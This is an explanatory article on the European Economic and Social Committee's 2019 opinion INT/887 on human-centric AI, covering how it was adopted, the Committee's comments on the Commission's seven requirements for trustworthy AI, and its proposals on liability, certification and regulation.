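# The European Economic and Social Committee's 2019 Opinion on "Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence" (INT/887)

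## What is the opinion, and how did it come about?

*Building trust in human-centric artificial intelligence* is an opinion of the European Economic and Social Committee (the EESC, or the Committee), an advisory body of the European Union (EU) whose members come from employers' organisations, workers' organisations and other civil society groups. The Committee adopted it on 30 October 2019 in reply to a policy paper of the same title (the Communication), which the European Commission, the EU's executive, had issued on 8 April. In it, the Commission endorsed seven requirements for trustworthy artificial intelligence (AI) from a set of non-binding ethics guidelines. The Committee is broadly favourable and supports the human-centric approach, but it regrets that the Commission has not yet proposed specific measures on consumer rights, system security and liability. It also wants the EU to work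 out which problems codes of ethics and voluntary commitments can address, and which need legislation with oversight and penalties.

The opinion has the reference INT/887 and the document number EESC-2019-01830. Its rapporteur, the member who drafts an opinion and steers it through the Committee, was Franca Salis-Madinier of France, from the Workers' Group. The opinion appears under two titles. The full English version is the EESC's *Human-centric artificial intelligence* (2019), while the Committee's web page, the EESC's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence (Communication)*, uses the Commission's longer title. The Official Journal, the EU's gazette, published the opinion on 11 February 2020 as notice 2020/C 47/09, starting on page 64 of issue C 47. The EESC's *Budowanie zaufania do sztucznej inteligencji ukierunkowanej na człowieka* (2020) is the Polish edition of that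 notice. The text is nine pages long, including the cover. It opens with fourteen conclusions, then discusses each of the seven requirements, and closes with a paragraph on regulation beyond Europe.

### The Committee and its powers

The Treaties of Rome created the Committee in 1957. According to its *Rules of Procedure* (2019), it had 350 seats in 2019, the maximum the Treaty allows. Germany, France, Italy and the United Kingdom held 24 each, and Cyprus, Luxembourg and Malta held five each. Member states propose candidates, and the Council of the EU, where national ministers sit, appoints members from among them for renewable five-year terms. Members do not take instructions from anyone while in office.

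The Committee conducts nearly all its business through three groups, which represent employers (Group I), workers (Group II) and the rest of organised civil society (Group III). The groups propose the rapporteurs. The Committee acknowledges in the preamble to its Rules that members' views are occasionally "diametrically opposed" and that discussions often require real negotiation. An opinion is therefore usually a compromise, and its wording may be milder than the rapporteur would have chosen alone.

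The Committee issues opinions under Article 304 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, one of the EU's two founding treaties. The European Parliament, the Council and the Commission must consult the Committee where the Treaties require it, and may do so whenever else they think fit. The Committee may also issue an opinion on its own initiative. It sends its opinions to all three institutions, but it cannot amend or block anything, and Article 304 does not oblige the institutions to follow its advice. An institution can set a deadline of one month or more, after which it may go ahead without an opinion. The rapporteur monitors the action taken on an opinion, and the bureau, the Committee's steering body, reviews such action every six months.

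The Commission was apparently not required to consult the Committee on the Communication, which would make this an optional referral rather than a mandatory one under the Committee's Rules. Compulsory consultation mostly concerns legislative proposals in particular fields, and the opinion on such a proposal normally cites the Treaty article for that field alongside Article 304. The Communication proposed no legislation, and INT/887 cites only Article 304.

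### Two earlier opinions on AI

The Committee had taken a position on AI before the Commission's expert group existed, adopting the own-initiative opinion *Artificial Intelligence* (INT/806) on 31 May 2017. The rapporteur was Catelijne Muller, a Dutch member of the Workers' Group, and her central idea was "human in command". In the Committee's press release, *Artificial Intelligence*, she described an approach in which "machines remain machines and people retain control over these machines at all times". She meant that people should be able to switch AI off and should also decide whether, when and how to use it, for instance in medical decisions or in care.

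The 2017 opinion identified eleven areas of concern, among them safety, privacy, work, democracy and warfare. Muller asked for a pan-European ethical code and for European norms and standards like those for food and household appliances. The Committee also called for a European AI infrastructure with open-source learning environments, test environments and high-quality data sets, possibly with a European certification or label. Two years later, INT/887 proposed another form of label, a Trusted-AI Business Certificate for companies that comply with the rules.

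The second opinion, INT/845, dealt with work. Its rapporteur was Salis-Madinier, who later held the same role for the EESC's *Une intelligence artificielle au service des travailleurs* (2025). The Committee adopted INT/845 on 19 September 2018 by 183 votes to 1 with 2 abstentions, according to the cover sheet of the Italian edition, the EESC's *L'intelligenza artificiale* (2018). By then the Commission had promised ethics guidelines, and the Committee tried to influence them in advance. According to the EESC's summary of the opinion, *Artificial intelligence*, it wanted the guidelines to set a limit on the interaction between workers and intelligent machines, and to include transparency principles for AI systems that managers use to recruit, assess and supervise staff. Other recommendations concerned ethics training for engineers, a European fund to help manage the digital transformation,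 and a clearer principle of legal responsibility.

INT/887 builds on both opinions. The EESC cites the 2018 opinion where it "reiterates" that employers must inform and consult workers before introducing AI that changes how work is organised or supervised. It cites both opinions where it insists on human control of machines.

It is harder to establish how much the earlier work influenced the Commission. On 9 March 2018 three commissioners announced that they would set up an expert group on AI. According to EU Reporter, Muller said that this fully met the requests in her opinion of nine months before. In 2019 the Committee claimed only that the Commission had taken up some of the principles the Committee had originally raised. The Commission traced the guidelines mainly to two other bodies, the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency and its advisory panel on ethics, the European Group on Ethics in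 Science and New Technologies. The order of events fits Muller's account but does not show that her opinion caused the Commission to act.

### The Communication and the Guidelines

In April 2018 the Commission published a European strategy on AI that aimed to raise the EU's technological and industrial capacity, prepare for social and economic change, and ensure a suitable ethical and legal framework. In June it appointed the High-Level Expert Group on AI (the expert group), with members from a wide range of stakeholders, to draft ethics guidelines and recommendations for broader AI policy. The expert group published a first draft of the guidelines in December 2018. The draft had received more than 500 comments by 18 January 2019, according to SwissCore's *Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence for Europe*. That month the Committee restated its demands, including those on transparency, in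 its position paper *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2019). The expert group delivered its revised text, the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI (the Guidelines), to the Commission in March.

The expert group wrote the Guidelines, and the Commission responded to them in its Communication, *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The Commission welcomed the Guidelines as valuable input for its policy-making and said it supported their requirements. When the Committee complains of missing measures in INT/887, it is addressing the Commission, which can propose laws, whereas the expert group could only advise.

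For the expert group, trustworthy AI has three components: it should comply with the law, fulfil ethical principles and be robust. From these components and the EU's values the group derived seven requirements, which the Commission explains in the Communication roughly as follows:

- **Human agency and oversight.** AI should help people make better-informed choices without limiting or misguiding their autonomy. The less oversight a human can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs.
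- **Technical robustness and safety.** Systems should cope with errors, resist attacks and manipulation, and have a fall-back plan in case of problems.
- **Privacy and data governance.** People should have full control over their own data, and developers should deal with biases and mistakes in a data set before they train a system on it.
- **Transparency.** Developers should document how a system reaches its decisions and explain them as far as possible. Users should know that they are interacting with AI.
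- **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness.** Developers should tackle bias from the start, consult the people whom a system may affect, and aim at equal access for persons with disabilities.
- **Societal and environmental well-being.** Developers and users should consider the effects of AI on the environment and on society as a whole, with particular care where it touches elections and political opinion.
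- **Accountability.** Internal and external auditors should be able to assess a system, and people who suffer unjust harm should have an accessible way to obtain redress.

All seven requirements are meant to apply to every AI system, though not equally strictly. The Commission gives the example that a system that recommends an unsuitable book is much less dangerous than one that misdiagnoses cancer, and could therefore be supervised less strictly.

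The European Commission states that the Guidelines are "non-binding and as such do not create any new legal obligations". Companies must still follow existing law, and the Commission points out that many provisions of EU law, such as those on safety, personal data and the environment, already reflect one or more of the requirements. The scheme therefore combined voluntary ethics with binding law from the beginning, since compliance with the law is one of the three components.

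The practical part of the Guidelines is the assessment list, a set of questions for checking whether an AI system meets the seven requirements. The Commission said it issued the Communication to launch a large-scale trial of this guidance. From June 2019 it invited all stakeholders to try out the list and suggest improvements, while the expert group was to run an in-depth review with public and private organisations. The Commission planned to evaluate the feedback by the end of 2019. The expert group would then revise the Guidelines in early 2020, and the Commission would propose any next steps only after that.

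### From referral to vote

The Committee's list of adopted texts, *Opinions*, dates the bureau's decision on INT/887 to 19 March 2019, almost three weeks before the Communication came out. Presumably the bureau knew the Communication was coming. The Commission formally requested the opinion on 3 June.

The section for the Single Market, Production and Consumption, one of the Committee's six specialist sections, prepared the opinion. Under the Committee's rules, a small study group normally discusses the subject without voting, and the rapporteur writes a draft based on its members' views. The section then votes on the draft, and the plenary, which all members attend, makes the final decision. The Committee's Consultative Commission on Industrial Change also contributed a supplementary opinion on AI in the car industry, which the section appended to its own text. The section adopted the opinion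 on 18 October.

Twelve days later it reached the plenary, where the main debate that afternoon was about Brexit, with the EU's chief negotiator Michel Barnier. The EESC (2019) agenda lists INT/887 as one of six opinions "to be put straight to the vote". Under Rule 54(4), as the Official Journal of the European Union (2019) printed it in July, the bureau may propose a vote without discussion if fewer than five members of the section voted against the text. The proposal fails if at least 25 members object, if somebody tables an amendment for discussion in the plenary, or if the section wants a debate.

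The listing therefore implies that at most four members voted against the opinion in the section, a vote for which the opinion gives a date but no figures. The plenary adopted the opinion by 198 votes to 1, with 4 abstentions. Those 203 votes correspond to 58 per cent of the seats, and the opinion would have passed even if every absent member had voted against it. The Committee must append to an opinion any amendment that the plenary rejected but that won at least a quarter of the votes. The only appendix to INT/887 is the supplementary opinion, so apparently no rejected amendment had that much support.

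Employers and workers both accepted the text, but the vote does not show how they reached agreement. Any bargaining between the groups would have taken place before the plenary, much of it probably in the study group, whose meetings are usually closed to the public. The near-unanimous vote is good evidence that the wording was acceptable across the Committee, but it does little to show that all three groups wanted the same things from it.

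On 4 November the Committee published a summary of the session (in its German edition, *Übersicht über die verabschiedeten Stellungnahmen*, 2019) and highlighted five points from INT/887: the consultation of workers, a certification system based on tests, the certificate for trustworthy companies, clear liability rules, and regular reviews of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. The pilot of the assessment list was still running, so the Commission had the Committee's advice before the expert group's review and before any decision on next steps.

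## What does it say about each of the seven requirements?

The Committee comments on the seven requirements in turn in points 4.1 to 4.7 of the opinion and rejects none of them. It openly criticises the Commission on three. It says the Commission neglects malicious use under robustness, stays too general on privacy, and fails to link climate policy with digital policy under well-being. Many of the Committee's additions concern work, which the Commission does not mention when explaining the requirements.

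### Human agency and oversight

The European Commission wants AI to support people's choices without undermining their autonomy, and describes three models of human oversight. With a "human in the loop", a person can intervene in every decision cycle, which the Commission considers neither possible nor desirable in many cases. With a "human on the loop", people can intervene while designing the system and then monitor its operation. With a "human in command", the model the Committee had argued for since 2017, a person also oversees the system's wider effects and decides on its use.

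The Committee supports human oversight and is stricter than the Commission on one point. It says people must always keep "the freedom to decide differently from the AI system", whereas the Commission mentions the ability to override a decision only as one possible part of human command. The Committee's wording helps a doctor who disagrees with a diagnostic system, but it does less for a job applicant whom a system has rejected, because the applicant has no decision to make. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already covered some such cases by giving people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The Commission cites that right in a footnote, but the Committee does not discuss it.

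Overriding a machine can also be dangerous. In the supplementary opinion on cars, the Consultative Commission on Industrial Change stresses that drivers keep control because they can switch off assistance systems at any time. But it believes that semi-automatic vehicles reduce road deaths, and it warns that some drivers switch the systems off because driving has become more complex.

Most of the Committee's other comments under this heading are about the workplace. The Committee says the duty to inform and consult workers should apply in both businesses and public administrations, and should cover AI that affects supervision, evaluation or recruitment. It asks only for consultation, so workers' representatives could not veto a system. It also lists the information and consultation of workers among the existing laws that AI must comply with, so it is partly asking employers to apply an existing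 duty to AI. It says the Commission should promote social dialogue (consultation and negotiation between employers and workers' representatives) on the uses of AI.

The Committee wants "particular attention" to misuse such as unlimited surveillance, the collection of health data and the sharing of data with third parties, but it proposes no limits on these practices.

The Opinion is more concrete about physical safety. It calls for clear standards to prevent harm when people and machines work together, and points to ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 document from the International Organization for Standardization on workspaces that people share with robots. Workers should also be trained to work with AI and robots and, above all, to stop them in an emergency, which the Committee calls the "emergency brake principle". The English text requires only this training, but in the German edition by the European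 Economic and Social Committee (2019), workers must be able to stop the machines, which implies that employers have to provide a way to do so.

### Technical robustness and safety

The Commission asks for systems that cope with errors, resist attacks and have a fall-back plan. The Committee calls for European security standards and certification based on tests. It also complains that the Commission pays "scant attention" to forecasting, preventing and prohibiting the malicious use of AI.

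The Opinion bases this complaint on *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a report by 26 authors from universities, AI companies and civil society groups. They define malicious use loosely, as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society, and consider only technology that existed or was plausible within five years. Their basic argument is that if AI can do work that used to need skilled people, attacks become cheaper, more people can carry them out, and attackers can reach more targets.

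The Committee adopts the report's division of threats into digital, physical and political security. In digital security, Brundage and colleagues expected AI to ease the trade-off attackers faced between reaching many victims and deceiving each one convincingly, for example by automating fraudulent messages tailored to the recipient. The Committee repeats the report's example of data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the data a system learns from. Its physical examples are the hacking of autonomous vehicles, drones and automatic weapons. Under political security it lists mass collection of personal data, targeted propaganda and manipulated video. Brundage and colleagues thought such political threats were most significant in authoritarian states, but they also feared for truthful public debate in democracies.

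The Committee's complaint is fair about people who use AI as a weapon, which the Commission hardly discusses. It is less fair about data poisoning and the hacking of vehicles, which the Committee gives as examples. These are attacks on AI systems, and the Commission does ask for resilience against both overt attacks and subtler manipulation of data or algorithms.

The Committee repeats three of the report's four main recommendations: public authorities should work closely with researchers, researchers should take the dual use of their work seriously, and more kinds of people should join the discussion. It leaves out the advice to borrow methods from more experienced fields such as computer security. It also refers to prohibition, whereas the report's subtitle refers to mitigation. A ban would be hard to draft because the same AI system can often serve good and bad ends. In the English version,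 the Committee wants better regulation of "products with malicious intent", which suggests products made to do harm. The EESC's Polish version refers to products that somebody could use with ill intent, which might include most general-purpose software.

The Commission also says, under this requirement, that processes should be in place to assess the risks of AI across different areas of application. The Committee attaches "the utmost importance" to how this assessment will work and to the indicators that assessors could use, and it regards the expert group's assessment list as a starting point. It does not suggest any indicators itself, but it connects the assessment with the fair distribution of the value that AI creates and insists that all countries and all citizens must benefit.

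The industrial change body offers at least a rough benchmark for driverless cars. It says they must be "almost 100% secure" and meet the same safety standards as trains or aircraft, even if strict testing slows European developers compared with competitors elsewhere.

### Privacy and data governance

The Commission says that people should have full control over their own data and that access to data should be "adequately governed and controlled". The Committee quotes only the second phrase and replies that general statements are not enough. In its view, who owns data and how companies may control and use them are still open questions, particularly for the internet of things (everyday objects that connect to the internet). Much like the Commission, it wants consumers to be able to access and control their data at all times, but it doubts that they can in practice.

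Its example is the connected car. The Committee calls the amount and type of data that cars send to their manufacturers "startling", and cites an article in *The New York Times*. Vehicle Service Pros' *Auto Care CEO Bill Hanvey* (2019) reported that the article was an opinion piece by Hanvey, president of the Auto Care Association, an American trade body for car repair and parts. According to FenderBender's *ACA President* (2019), Hanvey wrote that a wireless transmitter constantly sends performance and maintenance data to the manufacturer. He also cited an estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey that modern cars collect up to 25 gigabytes of data an hour, which doesn't measure how much they transmit.

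Hanvey was campaigning for car owners' right to their data, and independent repairers have a commercial interest in the same data. His article is reasonable evidence that cars gather a lot of information, but poor evidence of what European drivers know or control under the GDPR. The industrial change body worries instead about third parties such as Google, which would like comprehensive access to all vehicle data. It wants EU rules on access as soon as possible.

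The Committee proposes reviewing the GDPR and related legislation in the light of new technology. The German text again differs slightly, using a verb that means "revise". The Committee does not say which provisions it would change, and its own account suggests that weak enforcement is at least as much of a problem as the law itself. It notes that makers of connected devices already have to build in privacy from the design stage, yet consumers have little or no information and no means of control. A new version of the rule might not help much if companies are not following the existing one.

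### Transparency

The Commission asks developers to document how a system reaches its decisions, to explain them as far as possible, and to tell people what the system can and cannot do. For the Committee, an explanation should clarify the logic behind a decision and how AI influenced it, rather than the system's mechanism. A rejected rental applicant, for instance, would want to know which facts counted against them, and would gain little from a description of the program's calculations. The GDPR already entitled people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions, as the Commission points out in the Communication.

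Some systems are hard to explain, and the Committee gives the example of deep learning, which trains networks with many layers on large amounts of data. In such cases, it says, users must learn about the system's limits and risks instead. Taken literally, this is slightly weaker than the Commission's position that people should hear about capabilities and limitations in every case. The Committee is much stricter about systems that manage, evaluate or monitor workers, which must be explainable and have known parameters, without exception. Employers could hardly use deep learning for these purposes unless a fairly loose explanation is enough, but the Committee does not discuss this.

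Because complex systems are hard to explain, the industrial change body also recommends standard EU tests for bias, robustness and other limitations, which would give people a reason to trust a system even without a simple explanation. The Committee considers such tests a technical challenge and wants Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, to support them.

The Committee also agrees that users should know when they are interacting with AI, and expressly applies this to relations between patients and health professionals. It adds that consumers should know when a product they buy contains AI. The Committee quotes the Commission's sentence about interacting with AI but leaves out its final words, which require that users also know "which persons are responsible" for the system.

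Conversely, it also says users should be able to find out when a person is doing the work. The Committee cites two newspaper reports from May 2019, both about Google. One was about Duplex, which makes telephone bookings for users. About 25 per cent of the calls began with a person in a call centre and 15 per cent needed a person to intervene, according to Engadget's *Many Google Duplex calls are from real people instead of AI* (2019). When *The New York Times* tried the service, people completed three out of four successful bookings.

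The other report, The Guardian's *'A white-collar sweatshop': Google Assistant contractors allege wage theft* (2019), was about linguists working on Google's digital assistant. Their team had 40 to 50 full-time Google employees and about 200 temporary agency workers, according to a Fox News summary, and one employee called the arrangement exploitative.

Disclosure would solve the Duplex problem, because customers would know whether a machine or a person had made their booking. It would do much less for the linguists, whose complaint was about pay and conditions. The Committee recognises that this is also an issue of "concealed and unrecognised work", but it proposes only informing users. In June 2026, contractors who train AI for Uber and Google were still complaining of long hours and opaque dismissals (Bitter, 2026, *High pay, chaotic scheduling*).

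### Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness

The Commission concentrates on how bias gets into a system, for example through historical data, while the Committee focuses more on where bias affects people. It mentions profiling in recruitment, property letting and certain personal services, and sees "a real danger" that such profiling could become a powerful new tool of discrimination. It cites no cases, only the EU's equality directives. AI systems must comply with these directives, but the Committee also wants the EU to adapt them and, if appropriate, strengthen them and their enforcement.

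The Committee's practical proposal is to have equality bodies monitor AI systems for direct and indirect discrimination. EU law requires member states to set up these bodies to promote equal treatment. Discrimination is indirect when an apparently neutral criterion puts a particular group at a disadvantage. The Committee refers to two directives, which the footnotes of the EESC's Polish edition identify as Directive 2000/43/EC, on racial and ethnic origin, and Directive 2004/113/EC, on the equal treatment of men and women in access to goods and services.

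The Committee describes the bodies under both directives as responsible for "promoting gender equality", which looks like a mistake because one of the directives is about race. The German and Polish editions have the same phrase, so the error probably comes from the French original.

The choice of directives matters more, because neither covers disability, age, religion or sexual orientation. Equality bodies could monitor AI for discrimination on those grounds only where other laws gave them a wider mandate. They would presumably also need technical staff and access to companies' systems, but the Committee does not ask for either.

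### Societal and environmental well-being

The Commission wants developers and users to consider the effects of AI on the environment, society and democracy. The Committee correctly objects that the Commission, which only encourages sustainability in general terms, offers no specific way to link the climate transition with the digital one. The Committee itself names five sectors in which AI could help to cut greenhouse gas emissions: industry, transport, energy, construction and agriculture. It wants the EU to promote specific uses of AI in these sectors, but doesn't estimate how much they could reduce emissions.

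On social effects, the Commission says only that AI can improve social skills or contribute to their deterioration. The Committee responds with the example of persuasive design, in which developers of some social networks, games and video services use endless recommendations, reminders and notifications to keep users connected for as long as possible and collect more data on their behaviour. On the effects on children, it cites *Disrupted Childhood*, a 2018 report by Kidron, Evans and Afia for the 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's rights online. The Committee lists anxiety, aggression, sleeplessness and harm to education and social life, and concludes that the EU must prevent these effects. A single report from a campaigning organisation is a narrow basis for such a firm conclusion, and the Committee does not say whether prevention should mean a ban, design rules or something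 else.

The Committee also counts a sense of security at work as part of well-being. Digitalisation can undermine that security and cause stress, so companies should plan for change before any restructuring and train all workers continuously. The industrial change body adds that companies could capture the skills of experienced industrial workers in their systems and leave the workforce less skilled, a risk that training alone may not remove. Machine learning finds hidden patterns in data much as an experienced worker does, and it works best in controlled environments such as factories.

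The Committee looks largely to social dialogue to solve such problems. Salis-Madinier took a somewhat broader view in remarks published by European Interest, saying that AI should be "guided, shaped and anticipated by social and civil dialogue" involving consumers, non-governmental organisations and academics as well as employers and workers.

### Accountability

The Commission's main instruments here are audits, impact assessments and redress. The Committee argues that oversight of AI systems may not be enough to establish who is responsible or to build trust. Its reasons are that nobody can explain the decisions of machine learning systems in simple terms and that the systems are regularly updated. An inspector may therefore have examined a different version of the system from the one that later caused harm.

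The industrial change body gives the more fundamental reason, arguing that responsibility depends on intention and personality, which machines do not have. Even a perfect explanation would only show why a system made a decision. If a driverless car misread a road sign, engineers might trace the error to particular training images, but they would still not know whether the car maker, the software supplier or the operator should be responsible. Only a rule can settle that, so both bodies ask for clear rules that make people or companies responsible.

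The Commission also wants responsibility to rest with identifiable persons, but the Committee argues that supervision and documentation will not identify them unless the law specifies who they are. The Committee would also rather rely on trustworthy companies and professionals than on trustworthy algorithms, and its proposed business certificate is based on this idea.

### What the Committee leaves without comment

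The Committee broadly supports the Communication, so it may agree with the points it does not comment on. But some of these omissions affect its own demands. The European Commission wants external auditors to be able to examine AI, especially where it affects fundamental rights or safety. The Committee does not mention audits, and although it asks for tests that would allow companies to state that their systems are reliable, it does not say whether an outside body should carry them out.

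The Opinion also doesn't discuss trade-offs between the requirements, which the Commission calls "often unavoidable" and wants developers to handle methodically. Yet the Committee makes one itself when it accepts deep learning systems that nobody can fully explain, giving up some transparency, presumably for better performance. Its proposal for equality bodies could lead to another, since a body that looks for racial discrimination may need data on ethnic origin, which privacy rules strictly protect.

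The Committee also does not discuss the quality of data sets or the diversity of design teams, although both are relevant to the discrimination it fears. It addresses democracy only in part, warning against propaganda and manipulated video but leaving out the lawful use of AI in elections and political decision-making.

On the environment, the Committee considers what AI can do for the climate but not the energy and materials that AI consumes. The Commission does briefly encourage the "ecological responsibility of AI systems". In the supplementary opinion, the industrial change body comes closer to the issue by asking for the impact of connected and automated mobility to be weighed against the EU's commitment to a carbon-neutral, circular economy.

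The Committee never mentions disability in the text of its opinion, although equal access is part of the Commission's fairness requirement. One of the directives in the footnotes prohibits employment discrimination against disabled people, but that does not ensure that a blind person can use an application.

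## Did the Committee want binding rules in place of voluntary ethics?

The Committee wanted both binding rules and voluntary ethics. It expects trust in AI to come from a combination of values and principles, a regulatory framework and ethical guidelines (point 3.2). It also asks the EU to work out with all stakeholders which problems need legislation and which voluntary measures can address (points 1.4 and 3.3).

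The Committee does not say which problems need binding rules and which can be left to voluntary ethics. It gives no criterion for deciding, such as how severe the harm could be, and names no problem for which a code of ethics would be enough. Most of its concrete demands point towards law, especially those on liability, discrimination and malicious use, but it never proposes a single general law on AI like the later AI Act. Leaving the question open may have made the text easier for employers and workers to accept.

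The Committee finds that the Communication lacks measures on consumer rights, system security and liability, but not all of these would have to be laws. Security measures could include technical standards or money for testing. Liability rules would have to be law, because a voluntary code cannot give an injured pedestrian a claim against a car maker. Companies can divide the costs of accidents among themselves by contract, but the pedestrian has no contract with any of them.

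The Committee had been more direct in an earlier opinion on the Commission's 2018 AI strategy. According to the EESC's *Artificial intelligence for Europe (communication)*, it suggested "a clear, harmonised and mandatory legal framework" for AI, alongside ethics guidelines. In INT/887, the Committee again wanted both law and ethics. The wording is milder because it omits "mandatory", but the Committee does not withdraw its earlier proposal.

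### The wording in other languages

In the English version of point 1.1, the Committee says AI can bring positive change and involve risk, "which is why its use must be regulated". Taken alone, that sounds like a call for legislation. The German version, *Eine auf den Menschen ausgerichtete künstliche Intelligenz* (EESC, 2019), uses a verb with much the same meaning. But in the Polish version, the Committee refers to creating a framework for the use of AI, which could consist of laws, guidelines or both.

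All three are translations from French. A French verb such as *encadrer*, which can mean either "regulate" or "put a framework around", would explain the difference. In any case, the English word "regulated" is weak evidence that the Committee wanted legislation for everything, because the same list of conclusions allows for self-regulation.

Other differences between the versions also affect how binding the proposals sound:

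| Point | English | German | Polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1, the use of AI | "must be regulated" | must be "geregelt" (regulated) | needs "ramy" (a framework) |
| 3.2, the regulatory framework | "well-established" | "stark" (strong) | clearly defined |
| 1.8, preventing harm by autonomous systems | "standards" | "Standards" | "przepisy" (rules or legal provisions) |
| 1.12, what the rules should assign | "responsibility" | "Haftung" (legal liability) | "odpowiedzialność" (responsibility or liability) |

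The difference in point 1.8 could matter to a robot manufacturer because technical standards are usually voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory, whereas legal provisions are binding from the start. The German word in point 1.12 is also narrower than the English one, since a company can accept responsibility for a failure without owing anyone money.

### Four layers of rules

The Committee's demands fall into four layers, though it does not group them that way itself. The bottom layer is the law as it stood in 2019, which AI systems must always obey. The Committee lists the rules on personal data, product liability, consumer protection, non-discrimination, professional qualifications, and the information and consultation of workers. No company can replace these duties with a code of ethics. The Committee does not explain why it includes professional qualifications, the least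 obvious item, but presumably it was thinking of systems that do part of the work of doctors or other regulated professions.

The Committee also wants the EU to adapt existing law to digitalisation and AI, including the GDPR, the equality directives and the rules on product liability. In its conclusions, it asks the Commission to review the GDPR "on a frequent basis", but in its detailed comments it asks for a review without mentioning frequency.

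The Committee calls for new rules as well. It wants the EU to assign responsibility to natural persons or legal entities, introduce European security standards, and set standards that prevent harm when people work with machines. It also wants measures to prohibit malicious use. In point 1.14 it says that "we need an international agreement on trustworthy AI", which would develop standards and check regularly whether they are still relevant. In point 5.1 it asks only for a broad consensus in the G7 and G20, two groups of major economies, and for most countries to take part in standardisation. The Committee does not say whether it means a binding treaty or a non-binding consensus.

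The voluntary measures include codes of ethics, self-regulation, voluntary commitments and the expert group's assessment list. Certification and the business certificate are probably voluntary too, because the Committee does not say that companies must obtain them.

Collective agreements offer another option for AI at work, besides legislation and a code of ethics. They do not fit neatly into any layer, because employers and unions negotiate them voluntarily but are normally bound by them afterwards. In its supplementary opinion, the Consultative Commission on Industrial Change wants "collective agreements or law" to ensure fairness and protect workers' privacy when companies automate recruitment, promotion or monitoring.

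### Liability and insurance

The fullest argument for new liability rules is in the EESC's *Artificial intelligence in the automotive sector (supplementary opinion)*, which the industrial change body adopted on 2 October 2019. Ulrich Samm was the rapporteur and Monika Sitárová Hrušecká the co-rapporteur. According to the opinion, the body added it because of its previous experience with the car industry.

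Samm's group argues that machines cannot bear responsibility because they lack intention and personality, citing the German Ethics Council and Germany's academy of engineering sciences. It concludes that the rules must hold "humans or companies in charge" responsible.

The conclusion is sensible, but the argument does not fully support it. A company has no intentions apart from those of the people who run it, yet the law can hold it responsible. Some forms of liability require no bad intention from anyone. A more practical reason for holding people and companies responsible is that they can change how they build or use a system and, unlike a machine, can own assets with which to pay compensation.

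The group also wants a "standard liability" for cases where nobody can trace the process that led to a faulty decision. Suppose a driverless car brakes suddenly, another car hits it, and the records do not show why it braked. The injured driver might never find out whether the sensor, the software or the maintenance was at fault. A standard liability could establish in advance who pays. The group does not say who that should be or how much they would owe. Companies would have a reason to keep good records if the standard liability were stricter than the ordinary kind, but they might do better with untraceable systems if it were milder.

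The Committee adopted the demand for clear rules but left out the standard liability. It also changed the condition for assigning responsibility from "in the event of failures", which Samm's group wants, to "in the event of non-compliance". The Committee's wording would not clearly cover a system that complied with every rule and still injured someone.

Point 4.7.2 partly fills the gap. The Product Liability Directive of 1985 already made producers strictly liable, so they can be liable for harm from a defective product even if they were not at fault. The Committee wants adapted rules for products with digital content and for consumer services that can be dangerous, and it says consumers must be able to take legal action over harm caused by AI. Samm's group is more direct and asks the Commission to add specific rules on operating autonomous systems to the directive. The Committee does not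 mention product liability in its fourteen conclusions.

In its conclusions, the Committee calls the insurability of AI systems a "fundamental question" and wants the Commission to examine it as a priority, but it does not explain why. One likely reason is that a right to compensation is worth little if the responsible company cannot pay. Insurers could solve that problem, but they would first need to estimate how often a system will fail and what the failures will cost. Regular updates make a system's past record a poor guide to future failures, and a fault in widely used software could lead to many claims at once. Standard tests and clear liability rules would make both estimates easier. The Committee does not say whether insurance should be compulsory.

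### Certification and the business certificate

The Committee proposes to certify AI systems on the basis of tests, and also to certify whole companies through the Trusted-AI Business Certificate.

The Committee's publicity blurred this distinction. In November, the Spanish documentation centre CDE Almería relayed the Committee's announcement in *The EESC proposes a certification for artificial intelligence products* (2019). According to this notice, an independent body would test products for bias, robustness and safety, and companies could use the certificate to prove that their systems were safe. The body could be "an agency, a consortium or some other entity to be determined". The opinion mentions no such body, so this detail was an explanation given after the vote and not part of the Committee's formal advice.

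Samm's group proposed the business certificate sixteen days before the Committee's section adopted INT/887. The Committee kept the group's reasoning and mainly changed the basis of the certificate. Samm's group wanted to base it on the final version of the Guidelines, while the Committee would base it partly on the assessment list. The list was still in its pilot phase, so nobody could yet know exactly what a company would have to do to get the certificate.

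The Committee also leaves unclear which "rules" a certified company must follow. The German and Polish versions use words that can refer to technical standards as well as legal norms. If the Committee means the law, companies would earn the certificate partly by doing what they already have to do. The Committee does not say who would issue the certificate, how often anyone would check the holders, or when they could lose it. It also gives the certificate no legal effect, such as a presumption that a certified company has complied with the law.

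Trusting companies more than algorithms makes sense for accountability, because a company has assets, a court can order it to pay, and it usually remains the same legal person however often it updates its software. But a company's good reputation is poor evidence that a particular product is safe, since even a careful company can release a faulty system. A certificate for the whole business could also increase confidence in products that nobody has tested. Samm's group presents this wider effect as an advantage, because consumers could place their confidence in "a company and its products".

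Elsewhere, the same group says large data companies and the car industry have a "mixed record on transparency, compliance and co-operation", and that this record has often been against the public interest. Several of the Committee's examples, such as hidden contract work and apps that keep children online, also concern business decisions rather than faulty algorithms. A certificate would therefore need demanding checks to be worth much. Both bodies also want AI systems to be tested, and the certificate is more convincing as an addition to those tests than as a substitute.

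### An illustration: a recruitment system

To see how the layers would work together, suppose a retailer buys a system that ranks job applicants. The system has learnt from the retailer's past hiring decisions and gives unfairly low scores to people of one ethnic origin.

Existing law applies from the first day. The retailer must comply with data protection and equality law and, in the Committee's view, must inform and consult its workers before introducing the system. A rejected applicant might have a discrimination claim, but one person can hardly see a pattern that appears only across hundreds of applications. Adapted law could help, since the Committee wants equality bodies to monitor AI, and they could look for the pattern themselves.

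New rules would have to specify whether the retailer or the software supplier is responsible. Because discrimination is unlawful, the Committee's condition of "non-compliance" would cover the case. Its other proposals fit less well. Point 4.7.2 is about harm to consumers, and a job applicant is not obviously a consumer. The Committee's strictest demand for explainable systems covers the management, evaluation and oversight of workers but not recruitment, although its call for consultation does include recruitment.

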